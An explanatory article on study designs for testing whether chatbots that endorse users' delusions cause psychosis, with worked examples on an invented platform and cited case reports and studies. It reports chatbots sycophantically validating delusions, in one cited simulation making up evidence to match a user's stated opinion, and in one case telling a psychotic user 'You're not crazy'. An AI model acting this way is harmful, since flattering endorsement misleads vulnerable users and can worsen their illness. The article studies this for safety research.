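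Investigators can use many control windows. According to *A novel weighting method to remove bias from within-subject exposure dependency*, one analysis in Maclure's original article had 8,766, the number of hours in a year. Bots and colleagues describe a Hong Kong study of an antibiotic and heart attacks that compared the 14 days before each attack with 100 earlier windows of the same length, going back almost four years. Extra windows add precision, but the older a window is, the less it reflects the person's life just before the harm. Many chatbot users also don't have four years of logs.

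### When exposure is rising for everyone

The odds ratio of 2.4 is misleading if heavy endorsement was becoming more common across the platform, for example because the company had released a model version that endorses beliefs more readily. More users would then be exposed in the later week than in the earlier one, whether or not they came to harm.

One remedy is to add control windows after the harm, so that a steady trend in exposure balances out. But this works only if the harm doesn't change later exposure, and someone who has just left a psychiatric ward is unlikely to use the chatbot as before.

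Samy Suissa proposed another remedy in 1995, the case-time-control design. Investigators measure the trend in people who were not harmed and divide it out. The 1,200 invented controls already have index dates, so each has the same two windows as their case. Suppose 42 controls had heavy endorsement only in the last week and 35 only in the fourth week back. Their ratio is 42/35 = 1.2, and the corrected estimate is

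(36 / 15) / (42 / 35) = 2.4 / 1.2 = 2.0

The correction costs precision, because all four counts now contribute to the standard error:

√(1/36 + 1/15 + 1/42 + 1/35) = 0.383

The corrected 95% interval is 0.94 to 4.24, which includes 1. The correction loses as much precision as discarding 36% of the cases would, because the trend is itself uncertain: the controls' ratio of 1.2 has an interval of 0.77 to 1.88. With twenty controls per case and the same proportions, the corrected interval would be 1.06 to 3.77, and even unlimited controls would only narrow it to 1.10 to 3.65. It would be a mistake to report the uncorrected 2.4 just because its interval excludes 1. That interval is narrower only because it treats the trend as known to be zero.

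The correction also assumes that exposure would have risen equally among cases and controls if it had no link with harm. Bots and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail when cases are sicker and so take more medication before the event. Similarly, people who are becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more each week while their controls do not, and dividing by 1.2 does not correct for that extra rise.

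Future cases may make better controls than random users. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes this approach, the case-case-time-control design. A user who enters hospital in October could serve as a control for one who entered in May, since the two probably have more in common than either has with a random user. But the invented platform has at most 299 future cases to draw on, and fewer for cases late in the year. If the illness develops over many months, the October patient may also have been changing in May.

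### Exposure that starts and doesn't stop

In *Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?*, Maclure and Mittleman (2000) reviewed the design's first decade and concluded that it works best when exposure is intermittent, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is abrupt. Researchers had also tried the design on single lasting changes in exposure and on illnesses with a gradual onset.

Heavy endorsement may not be intermittent. Suppose a chatbot that starts heavily endorsing a user's beliefs never stops. No case could then be exposed in the fourth week back and unexposed in the last week, so the 15 in the table would be 0. Any case whose chatbot started between the two windows would count as evidence of harm, and the odds ratio would be infinite even if endorsement were harmless. In practice, a milder version of this problem arises whenever some people start a drug and stay on it. Bots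 and colleagues call it persistent-user bias and find that adding controls reduces it but does not eliminate it.

Using many control windows can bias the estimate. *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency* simulated a lasting exposure that multiplied risk by four. Standard conditional logistic regression gave the correct estimate with one control window but 7.8 with sixty. The older Mantel–Haenszel method still gave four. For each person exposed in the hazard window, it counts the unexposed control windows, and for each person unexposed in the hazard window, it counts the exposed ones. The odds ratio is the first total divided by the second. With three control windows, a user exposed in the hazard window and one control window would add two to the first total, while a user exposed only in two control windows would add two to the second.

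### The self-controlled case series

*Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation* (Farrington, 1995) describes a related method, the self-controlled case series, which also needs only people who had the outcome. Investigators follow each case through a fixed observation period, such as a calendar year, and compare how often harm occurs in exposed and unexposed time. In a case-crossover study, investigators start from the date of the harm and look back for exposure, whereas in a self-controlled case series they take the exposure dates as given and examine when the harm occurred relative to them.

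Suppose a user spends e weeks exposed and u weeks unexposed. Their rate of harm is λ per unexposed week and ρλ per exposed week, where ρ is the rate ratio that the investigators want. Given that the user had exactly one event during the period, the probability that it fell in exposed time is

ρλe / (ρλe + λu) = ρe / (ρe + u)

This is the conditional likelihood for a user harmed in exposed time. For a user harmed in unexposed time, it is u / (ρe + u). The personal rate λ cancels, as r did in the case-crossover study. Investigators multiply these likelihoods across all cases and find the ρ that maximizes the product.

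On the invented platform, a week is exposed if a heavy-endorsement week fell in the previous four weeks. Suppose 180 of the 300 cases were exposed at some time in the year, each for 16 of the 52 weeks, and 90 of them entered hospital in an exposed week. If endorsement had no link with harm, only about 55 would have done so. The estimate is

ρ = (90 / 16) / (90 / 36) = 2.25

with an interval of 1.68 to 3.01. It is narrower than the case-crossover interval because the investigators used the whole year, but they had to label 52 weeks for every case instead of two.

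The 120 cases who were never exposed do not affect this simple calculation. They become useful if risk also varies with age or season, because they show how admissions vary without exposure. Investigators can then also divide each person's time by season and estimate a separate factor for each season.

The method can detect a strong short-term effect from very few cases. In *The self-controlled case series method*, Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005) analyse ten children in Oxford who had viral meningitis in their second year of life. The suspected risk period was days 15 to 35 after a vaccine containing a particular live mumps strain. For nine of the children, these 21 days fell within the year of observation, and five of the ten diagnoses occurred in them. Adjusted for age, the rate of diagnosis was 12 times as high in those days as at other times, but the confidence interval ran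 from 3.0 to 48, so the size of the effect was very uncertain.

### When the harm changes what comes after it

A self-controlled case series normally includes time after the event, so the event must not affect later exposure. A hospital admission could easily do so, because patients may lose access to their phones or decide to stop using the chatbot.

To see how much this matters, suppose endorsement has no link with harm. Every case enters hospital halfway through a 50-week observation period and then stops using the chatbot. Before admission, each was exposed in 5 of 25 weeks, so 60 of the 300 cases enter hospital in an exposed week by chance. The investigators count 5 exposed and 45 unexposed weeks for each person, and get

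(60 / 5) / (240 / 45) = 2.25

This is the same figure as the apparent link above, produced entirely by what happened after admission.

Whitaker and colleagues suggest treating the days just before exposure as a separate period when the event affects exposure only briefly. For example, babies with a dangerous bowel obstruction rarely receive a polio vaccine until they recover. In the data the team analysed, the rate of obstruction in the 14 days before the third dose was 0.18 times the usual rate. Treating those days separately lowered the estimated rate ratio for the third and fourth weeks after the dose from 2.14 to 1.91. Investigators could do the same for chatbot users who return to their old habits soon after leaving hospital, but not for users whose habits change for good. Bots and colleagues add that separating this period can itself introduce bias.

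Investigators could also start observation at the first exposure and ignore later ones. On the platform, they would compare the four weeks after a user's first heavy-endorsement week with the rest of the planned year. This way, it doesn't matter whether the admission prevented further exposure. However, many users would have more heavy-endorsement weeks later, and this analysis would count those weeks as unexposed. Bots and colleagues point to an extension that handles repeated exposures by estimating what would have happened without the event, and free software exists for it.

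The method also assumes that the event doesn't shorten the observation period. In *Self-Controlled Case Series Analysis with Event-Dependent Observation Periods*, Farrington, Anaya and colleagues studied antipsychotic drugs and stroke, which is often soon fatal. In simulations based on their data, the standard method typically gave a ratio of about 1.3 when the true ratio was 1. They corrected this by modelling how long observation lasts after a stroke. The same correction might help if users delete their accounts some weeks after a crisis, provided their exposure doesn't change in the meantime.

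It can't be used when the event is death itself. If observation always ends on the day of death, the length of observation determines the date of death, and the likelihood equals 1 for every value of ρ. Investigators can instead start the observation period at the first exposure and continue it to the planned end of the study, even after the person has died.

*Death following partner bereavement* avoided the problem because the exposure was the death of someone the patient lived with, which researchers could still observe after the patient died. A user's chat log ends when the user dies, but investigators can still observe when later model versions are released. If a company switched different groups of users to a new version on different dates, investigators would know when each user who died would have been switched. If everyone switched on the same day, they couldn't separate the effect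 of the new version from the effects of anything else that changed then.

For most admissions and deaths, a case-crossover study with earlier control windows is simpler because it doesn't use data from after the harm.

### Sudden harms

Self-comparison suits a short exchange that might set off a sudden act, such as one night's conversation before an episode of self-harm. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide* applied it to suicide, using Swedish national registers for a case-crossover study of people who had recently started a common type of antidepressant. The method assumes that any effect appears within hours or days rather than years.

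For chatbots, the hazard window might be the evening before the episode, and the control windows the same hours on the same weekday in earlier weeks. The exposure might be a reply that fails to discourage self-harm. Investigators should compare only evenings on which the user mentioned suicidal thoughts. Otherwise they would mostly find that people mention such thoughts more often before harming themselves. Even then, the user may have been doing worse on the evening before the episode for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Studies of antidepressants have the same problem, because people often start taking them when they are getting worse.

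The time of the event has to be exact. If a hospital record gives only the time of arrival, the hazard window may include messages the user wrote after the act. Bots and colleagues advise that anyone studying effects within minutes must know the minute of the event.

Comparing people with themselves also doesn't correct for how they were selected for the study. Whitaker and colleagues consider haphazardly collected cases unsuitable, because investigators must find cases independently of exposure. Cases drawn from lawsuits would still exaggerate the link between shocking replies and harm if families are more likely to sue when the chatbot gave such a reply on the last night.

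### Slow spirals

These designs are much less suited to delusional spirals, because if harm builds up over weeks, the total amount of endorsement may matter more than its timing. For example, if two hypothetical users each received 20 endorsing messages over four weeks, user A might receive them at a steady rate and user B mostly in the last week. If both became ill, A would be exposed in both windows and contribute nothing to the estimate, while B would count as evidence of a link. The designs could therefore miss almost all of a large cumulative effect.

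Chatbot memory adds to the problem because some chatbots save details from earlier sessions and use them in later ones. A belief endorsed in March can return in April without the user mentioning it. Drug researchers often leave a gap between windows so that one dose wears off before the next window begins. Bots and colleagues describe a study with a 30-day gap, and the invented study leaves two weeks, but stored memories don't fade over either period. If six of the 15 cases exposed only in the fourth week back became ill because of that exposure, they count against a link when they should count for it. Excluding them would raise the odds ratio to 36/9 = 4.

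A user's health and circumstances also change over time, which makes it hard to choose a control window. The Danish man's family noticed a difference eight weeks before his admission, so the last week and the fourth week before admission may both fall within his illness. Investigators could move the control window back to before he uploaded his diary. Exposure would then differ sharply between the windows, but so might his sleep, his mood and the strain of his thesis.

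Bots and colleagues recommend comparing different people when the start of a disease is unclear. Whitaker and colleagues describe case series with very long risk periods, including studies of a vaccine and autism, but age confounds these more easily. Starting observation at the first exposure doesn't help here, because it works only if the risk period ends and leaves later time for comparison.

It may be more promising to study an outcome that changes from day to day than a single admission. *The Case Time Series Design* (Gasparrini, 2021) combines comparison within each person with methods for long series of repeated measurements. If users agreed to wear sleep trackers, investigators could test whether they slept less after evenings of heavy endorsement than after their other evenings. This could test one way endorsement might lead to psychosis, though it wouldn't show that it does.

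### Windows, sessions and gaps in the log

Investigators should repeat the analysis with windows of different lengths. An hour is too short for a pattern defined over seven days, while a month may hide the effect of a single night. Week-long windows help because each includes one weekend.

Investigators could instead compare the last session before the harm with the same user's earlier ones. A session could be defined as a run of messages with no gap longer than 30 minutes. This leaves out time when the chatbot was closed, but sessions differ in length. If 2% of chatbot messages endorse an implausible belief, independently of one another, a session with 20 chatbot messages has a 33% chance of containing at least one endorsement, and a session with 100 has an 87% chance. If sessions grow longer before harm, endorsement will appear more common even if the chatbot endorses beliefs at the same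 rate. Comparing the share of chatbot messages that contain an endorsement avoids this problem, but hides any harm that endorsement does by keeping people talking.

The odds ratio also depends on whether weeks without use are counted. Suppose 12 of the 36 cases exposed only in the last week hadn't opened the chatbot in the fourth week back, and 3 of the 15 exposed only in the fourth week back hadn't opened it in the last week. Among users active in both weeks, the odds ratio is 24/12 = 2.0, with an interval of 1.00 to 4.00. The original 2.4 compares heavy endorsement with everything else, including not using the chatbot. The 2.0 is more useful to a company deciding whether to change the chatbot's replies.

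Use of another account or product is harder to handle because it looks like no use. If nine of the 36 had moved from a rival chatbot within the last three weeks, their earlier exposure would be missing. Excluding them would lower the odds ratio to 27/15 = 1.8. Users who leave the platform shortly before harm cause the opposite error, because any endorsement they receive elsewhere in the last week goes unrecorded.

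In the simulation of lasting exposure, a true ratio of four was estimated as 5.9, even with one control window, when 30% of simulated patients dropped out of the data because they switched drugs. Adding controls corrected the estimate, but on a chatbot platform this would work only if unharmed users switched products in the same way as harmed users. Investigators can require an active account throughout both windows, but users can keep an account active while doing most of their talking elsewhere.

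## Message-by-message influence between user and chatbot

A case-crossover study compares whole days or weeks, so it can't show what happens between one message and the next. In a week when the chatbot often endorses a user's delusion, its endorsements may be strengthening the delusion, or the delusion may be growing anyway while the chatbot merely echoes it. Both could produce the same odds ratio, but a less agreeable chatbot would prevent harm only in the first case. The second case has precedents in radio and television, which, as Mehta and colleagues point out, shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

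### How a feedback loop could work

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that user and chatbot amplify each other's beliefs. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot confidently validates it. The user becomes more certain and writes more strongly. The chatbot, which receives the whole conversation again before each reply, then adapts to the stronger version. The title refers to a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share and mutually reinforce a delusion.

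To illustrate the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play both sides of 300 ten-turn conversations. Each began with the user saying that their team had not invited them to lunch. Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia. Each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot. But a language model playing a user may adapt to a conversation more readily than a person would. The researchers accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and they describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

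The loop doesn't require a gullible user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who starts undecided between a true and a false claim and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule after every reply. In each round she states an opinion, and the more confident she is in a claim, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, making it up if necessary.

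The user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each reply in favour of the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Twelve more replies for the claim than against it take her from 50% to over 99% confidence. Over 100 rounds, an impartial chatbot almost never brought her to that confidence, while one that was always sycophantic did so half the time. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence, or warning her about sycophancy, made this rarer but did not eliminate it. So sycophancy is enough to mislead even a flawless reasoner, at least one with no other source of information. Real logs are needed to find out whether it misleads real users.

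### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues looked for a feedback loop between user and chatbot in the logs of the 19 harmed users. An LLM had labelled whether each of the 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion. The researchers then modelled four pathways of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages.

The model predicts the log-odds that a message is delusional, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds. For a user's message, the formula is

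log-odds = baseline + β₁ × (trace of the chatbot's delusional messages) + β₂ × (trace of the user's own delusional messages)

Each delusional message adds 1 to a trace, which then fades exponentially:

new trace = e^(−λ) × (old trace + new delusional messages)

The trace fades by one step each time the speaker being predicted takes a turn. A single delusional message adds β × e^(−λn) to the log-odds n turns later, and its influence halves every ln(2)/λ turns. If new delusional messages arrive before the old ones have faded, their effects add up. The formula for chatbot messages has the same form. Each user has their own baselines and strengths (β), while the decay rates (λ) are the same for everyone.

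The table gives the average strengths, and the last three columns apply the formula to a single delusional message.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Added log-odds at next turn | At second turn | At third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
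| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

More than three-quarters of the 5.68 has decayed by the chatbot's next reply, so it overstates the user's influence. The remaining 1.25 multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by e^1.25, or about 3.5. With average baselines and no earlier delusional messages, the probability rises from 7% to 21%. After a delusional chatbot message, the probability that the user's next message is delusional rises from 4.8% to 7.9%.

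The two curves cross where 5.68 × e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86n), which gives

n = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) = 2.3

From the third turn on, the chatbot influences the user more than the user influences the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. But both influences are small by then. Summed over all later turns, one delusional user message adds more to the chatbot's log-odds (1.61) than one delusional chatbot message adds to the user's (0.92).

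Even so, at a typical moment in these logs, the chatbot's accumulated influence on the user (0.38) was larger than the user's on the chatbot (0.24), mainly because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages as the users.

The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest, averaging 1.09. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. They recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a delusional reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one. Researchers can also test this influence without putting anyone at risk by removing the chatbot's earlier endorsements from a saved conversation, generating the next reply again, and checking whether it is less delusional. This method can't show how a person would have responded.

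### Testing the path from chatbot to user

To test whether chatbots only echo their users, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user. They compared the two versions by likelihood, the probability each assigns to the labels in the logs. The log-likelihood was about −130,193 without the path and −128,699 with it. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference, is 2988.49. It has three degrees of freedom because removing the path removes three parameters: its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate. If the path made no difference, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only about 5% of the time.

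The statistic is so large partly because there are 180,921 user messages. On average, the fuller model gives each observed label a probability about 0.8% higher than the simpler model does. The chatbot's messages almost certainly help to predict the user's, but only slightly.

This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. X Granger-causes Y if the history of X improves predictions of Y beyond what all the other measured histories can do, including Y's own (Yuan and Shou, 2022, *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*). A falling barometer Granger-causes storms if nobody has measured anything else about the weather, even though it doesn't actually cause them. Granger's original definition avoided this problem by assuming access to "all the information in the universe". *Qualitative Approximations to Causality*, a paper on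 clinical psychology, warns that researchers who have only their own measurements can wrongly assume that they have dealt with common causes.

### Hidden changes in the user

The user's state of mind could be one common cause. The model gives each user a single baseline for their entire log, which may cover more than a year, so it has no term for a user gradually becoming ill.

Suppose a user sends 100 messages while well and 100 while unwell. When he is well, 2% of his messages are delusional and 5% of the chatbot's messages endorse a delusion. When he is unwell, the figures are 40% and 60%, because the chatbot responds to his changed tone. Within each period, no message affects any later one. Among the points in the log where his last message was not delusional, his next message is delusional about 35% of the time if the chatbot has just endorsed a delusion, and about 10% of the time if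 it has not. The chatbot appears to influence him strongly, but the difference arises only because its endorsements are more common when he is unwell.

The short half-life is some evidence against this explanation. An illness that develops over weeks should produce dependence that lasts for many turns, much of which could appear in the model as slower self-influence. But a change of topic could produce short-lived dependence. If a user moves from a theory of everything to a recipe, delusional content will drop in both the user's and the chatbot's messages within a turn or two.

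Researchers could give each conversation its own baseline, or let the baseline change over time, to see how much of the 1.25 remains. This would account for slow changes but not for changes of topic within a conversation.

### Errors in the labels

Labelling errors can make a chatbot that only echoes its user look influential. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion exactly when the user's last message was delusional, and has no effect on the user. The user's next message is delusional 80% of the time after a delusional message and 5% of the time after any other. The annotator labels the chatbot's messages perfectly but misses 20% of the user's delusional messages.

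If the annotator has labelled a user's message as ordinary but the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion, the annotator must have missed a delusion in the user's message. The user's next message will then be delusional 80% of the time, and the annotator will flag it 64% of the time, compared with 4% when the reply endorses nothing. The chatbot's reply predicts the user's next message only because it reveals what the annotator missed. Adding more of the user's history would reduce this false influence but not eliminate it.

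*On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors‐In‐Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2018) proves a general version of this for continuous measurements. Errors in the supposedly affected series, here the user's messages, can create false Granger causality, but errors only in the supposed cause cannot. Small errors create only small distortions, but the errors in these logs are not small. The annotator missed 20% of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, and a third of the user messages it flagged were false alarms. *Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity* describes the same problem in research on brain signals, where a real influence in one direction can produce a false one in the other.

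The annotator also reads the three preceding messages, so what the chatbot wrote can affect the label on the user's reply. If the chatbot has just told a user that they can bend time, the annotator may label a polite "that makes sense" as delusional. Part of the chatbot's apparent influence on the user would then come from the labelling.

When the user and chatbot alternate messages, the annotator sees the chatbot's last two messages as it labels a user's message. According to the model, 82% of a chatbot message's influence on the user falls within those two turns. Only 24% of its influence on the chatbot's own later messages falls on the one turn where the annotator can still see it. The annotator's context window could therefore explain much more of the chatbot's apparent influence on users than of its influence on itself. Researchers could check this by relabelling a sample of user messages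 with the chatbot's replies hidden or replaced, then refitting the model.

### What the model leaves out

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats the labels as free of error, and that temporal dependence is weaker evidence than an experiment, which would be unethical here. They warn against reading the findings as causal or applying them to all chatbot users. They call the results "consistent with feedback loops" on their project page, but there and in the paper they also write that chatbots "exert" influence on humans, which sounds causal.

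The labels describe what people wrote rather than how firmly they believed it. The model also covers only endorsements, so it can't show whether a chatbot that disagrees with a user weakens the delusion, strengthens it, or drives the user to another product.

The model resets all traces to zero when a new conversation begins, so it can't detect influence that carries over from earlier ones. Such influence may matter most in a slow spiral. A half-life of 0.81 turns therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot's endorsement stops affecting users within minutes.

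### Fitting the model to controls

All 19 users were harmed, so nobody knows whether the chatbot-to-user strength of 1.25 is unusual. Unharmed users who enjoy discussing fringe physics might have the same figure. If so, the figure would describe how people discuss strange ideas with a chatbot and would not be a precursor of harm. Harmed users might still differ from unharmed users in how many delusional messages they received.

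Controls would also show how much of the apparent influence comes from the method. Changes of topic and the annotator's use of context should create some false signs of influence in unharmed users' logs too. If these errors are equally common in both groups, the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's estimate alone. But an illness that changes both sides of the conversation would mainly affect the cases, so comparing them with controls would not remove its effect.

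Investigators would have to fit the model only to messages from before each index date. They would also have to limit both cases and controls to people whose chatbots sometimes endorsed delusions, since a log with no such messages can't show how the user responds to them. This would narrow the study to whether, among people who receive such messages, those whose own messages follow the chatbot's more closely are at greater risk.

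Nineteen controls would probably be too few to show whether chatbot-to-user influence differs between harmed users and controls. The 95% interval for its strength among harmed users runs from 0.88 to 1.61. If 19 controls gave an equally precise estimate, the interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 0.52 either side of the estimated difference. The controls' average would have to be about 0.73 or lower, little more than half the harmed users' figure, for that interval to exclude zero.

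## Confounding and illness that began before the conversation

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in San Francisco who became psychotic for the first time after long conversations with ChatGPT. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescribed stimulant. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began asking GPT-4o, along with more ordinary questions, whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" him. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours afterwards she was in a psychiatric hospital with delusions that she could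 communicate with him.

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who wrote the case report, gives three possible explanations for such cases in the article from UCSF. The chatbot may cause a psychosis that the person would otherwise never have had. It may make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or become more severe. Or heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. A less agreeable chatbot would prevent the illness under the first explanation, delay it or make it milder under the second, and make no difference under the third.

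The woman's log shows that she was already looking for something she was "supposed to find" when she started asking about her brother, so the delusion may have been forming before ChatGPT encouraged it. But ChatGPT encouraged it just before she entered hospital, and Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped the delusions to form. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in their work, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

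Three months later she relapsed. By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues think the relapse supports the view that the role of chatbots is more coincidental than causal. The support is weak because her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had again slept little, and a second episode may be easier to trigger than a first.

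### Early illness

In a study of many users, the third explanation is called reverse causation: the illness leads to the exposure. A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, makes the problem easier to see:

endorsement ← implausible messages ← early illness → hospital admission

Early illness is a confounder here, so endorsement and admission will occur together even though neither causes the other. Matching on age and sex doesn't remove this confounding. Comparing users with themselves doesn't either, because the illness changes over time.

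The prodrome can be much longer than a four-week look-back window. Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, used software to search the health records of 1,545 people in south London with a first episode of psychosis. Among patients with a recorded prodrome, the first psychotic symptom was recorded an average of about 18 months (median 12 to 13) before a cutoff set six months before diagnosis, or about two years before diagnosis on average. The researchers used this cutoff because diagnosis often comes late. The study included only patients with earlier psychiatric notes, which probably excluded many people who fell ill quickly. *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders*, which counts a wider range of early symptoms, reports a mean prodrome of 30.5 months before psychotic disorders.

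Even open psychosis often goes untreated for more than four weeks. *Prodromal symptoms and the duration of untreated psychosis in first episode* reports a median of 58 days for patients who fell ill as adults and 91 days for those who fell ill younger. If treatment starts at admission, more than half of such patients are already psychotic throughout the four-week window.

Suppose that early symptoms multiply the risk of admission by 30 on the invented platform, and that 12% of exposed users have them, compared with 1.5% of unexposed users. Take the risk of a user without symptoms as 1. The average risk is then 1 + 29 × 0.12 = 4.48 among exposed users and 1 + 29 × 0.015 = 1.435 among unexposed users, even if endorsement does nothing. Early symptoms therefore inflate the odds ratio by a factor of

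4.48 / 1.435 = 3.12

Dividing the observed 3.86 by 3.12 gives 1.24, with a 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.69, so most of the apparent link disappears and chance could account for the rest.

The assumed share of users with symptoms is plausible. Together, the two percentages mean that 2.55% of all users have early symptoms, which is close to the 2.4% of young adults in the community who met criteria for a high risk of psychosis in *Prevalence and clinical relevance of interview-assessed psychosis-risk symptoms*. The multiplier of 30 is harder to judge. It implies that about 0.5% of people with early symptoms enter hospital each year. *Comprehensive review of multidimensional biomarkers in the ShangHai At Risk for Psychosis* cites an analysis in which 21.7% of 2,502 high-risk people became psychotic within a year. The true multiplier could still be well above 30, even though people whom clinicians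 have identified as high-risk are probably more ill than others with similar symptoms, and not everyone who becomes psychotic enters hospital.

| Early symptoms multiply risk by | Inflation of the odds ratio | Odds ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| 30 | 3.12 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 5.18 | 0.74 |

Investigators who have to guess the multiplier could therefore conclude that endorsement doubles the risk, or that it lowers it.

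### Looking further back and adjusting for messages

One remedy is to exclude the weeks just before the index date and look for exposure earlier. An eight-week gap would remove much of the untreated psychosis but little of a two-year prodrome. Excluding two years would remove most of the prodrome, but also any effect that takes weeks or months to develop, and many users haven't had an account for that long. If the odds ratio falls as the window moves back, it could be because the early illness was milder then or because endorsement has a short-lived effect.

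A second remedy is to compare users who had sent similar messages. Chatbot researchers have an advantage here over drug researchers, because the log of a text conversation contains almost all the information the chatbot had about its user. A doctor who prescribes an antidepressant can see how ill the patient looks, which the records may not show. If investigators could compare users who had sent identical messages, early illness could hardly affect whose beliefs the chatbot endorsed. Chatbot replies are also usually partly random, so the same message may get an endorsement one day and a challenge the next.

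In practice, no two users send identical messages, and labels such as "implausible belief" capture only part of what a chatbot responds to. If 12% of exposed users and 8% of unexposed users with similar messages had early symptoms, the inflation would fall from 3.12 to 1.35, where 1 means no inflation. As with hours of use, investigators should adjust only for messages sent before the endorsement began.

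The method works better for single replies than for heavy-endorsement weeks. A user can receive five endorsements in a week only by coming back repeatedly, and someone who is becoming ill may come back for reasons that don't appear in their earlier messages.

### Sleep loss, drugs, isolation and life events

Sleep loss can create the same kind of link:

endorsement ← night-time chatting ← sleep loss → hospital admission

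But an absorbing conversation can also keep someone awake. *What is schizophrenia* lists both disrupted sleep and social withdrawal among the common features of the prodrome. A sleepless night may therefore be a separate cause of psychosis, an early symptom of it, or the means by which a chatbot brings it on. Investigators should adjust for sleep loss in the first two cases but not in the third, at least if they want to estimate the full effect of endorsement.

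Social isolation may also come before heavy chatbot use or result from it. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project had collected through an online form. Social isolation appears in 56.8% of them and loss of sleep in 15.7%. But the form for relatives and friends lists isolation as a type of harm caused, and asks whether the person withdrew from real-world relationships. We therefore can't tell from the 56.8% how many people were isolated before they started using a chatbot heavily.

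Drug use is easier to classify as a confounder, because a chatbot is less likely to have caused it. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, report another patient with both AI psychosis and substance-induced psychosis. In such cases the drug could cause the psychosis and also lead to long, excited conversations that give the chatbot more to endorse. Prescribed stimulants could do the same.

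Life events such as a bereavement can raise the risk of illness and also give someone a reason to confide in a chatbot. Investigators can date a death or a divorce using sources outside the log, so they can at least establish whether it came before the heavy chatbot use. Drugs and life events appear in the log only if the user mentions them, and someone who is already ill may disclose more. Interviews and health records would cover these factors more evenly.

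### When distress is both cause and effect

Distress can lead to longer conversations, which can cost sleep and lead to more distress. A causal diagram of this process needs a separate point for each week:

endorsement in week 1 → poor sleep → endorsement in week 2

poor sleep → hospital admission

Poor sleep is part of the effect of the first week's endorsement, and it also confounds the effect of the second week's. Epidemiologists call this time-varying confounding, and ordinary adjustment can't correct for it.

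Suppose that half of 40,000 users happen to receive heavy endorsement in week 1. 40% of them then sleep poorly, compared with 20% of the others. Poor sleepers chat more, so 75% of them receive heavy endorsement in week 2, compared with 25% of good sleepers. The risk of admission is 1% for poor sleepers and 0.1% for good sleepers, and endorsement in week 2 has no effect on admission.

Week 1 endorsement does cause harm, with 92 hospital admissions among users who received it and 56 among those who did not. Week 2 endorsement is harmless but looks even worse, with 97 admissions among 16,000 exposed users and 51 among 24,000 unexposed users. Adjusting for sleep corrects the week 2 result but makes the week 1 result wrong.

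| Analysis | Risk ratio for week 1 endorsement | Risk ratio for week 2 endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| No adjustment | 1.64 | 2.85 |
| Adjusting for sleep | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marginal structural model | 1.64 | 1.00 |

A marginal structural model solves the problem by weighting users instead. Each user's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the exposure they actually had, given their history. A poor sleeper who received heavy endorsement in week 2 gets a weight of 1/0.75 = 1.33, while a good sleeper who received it gets 1/0.25 = 4. After weighting, 30% of both the exposed and the unexposed in week 2 are poor sleepers, so sleep no longer distorts the comparison, and the effect of week 1 endorsement on sleep is preserved.

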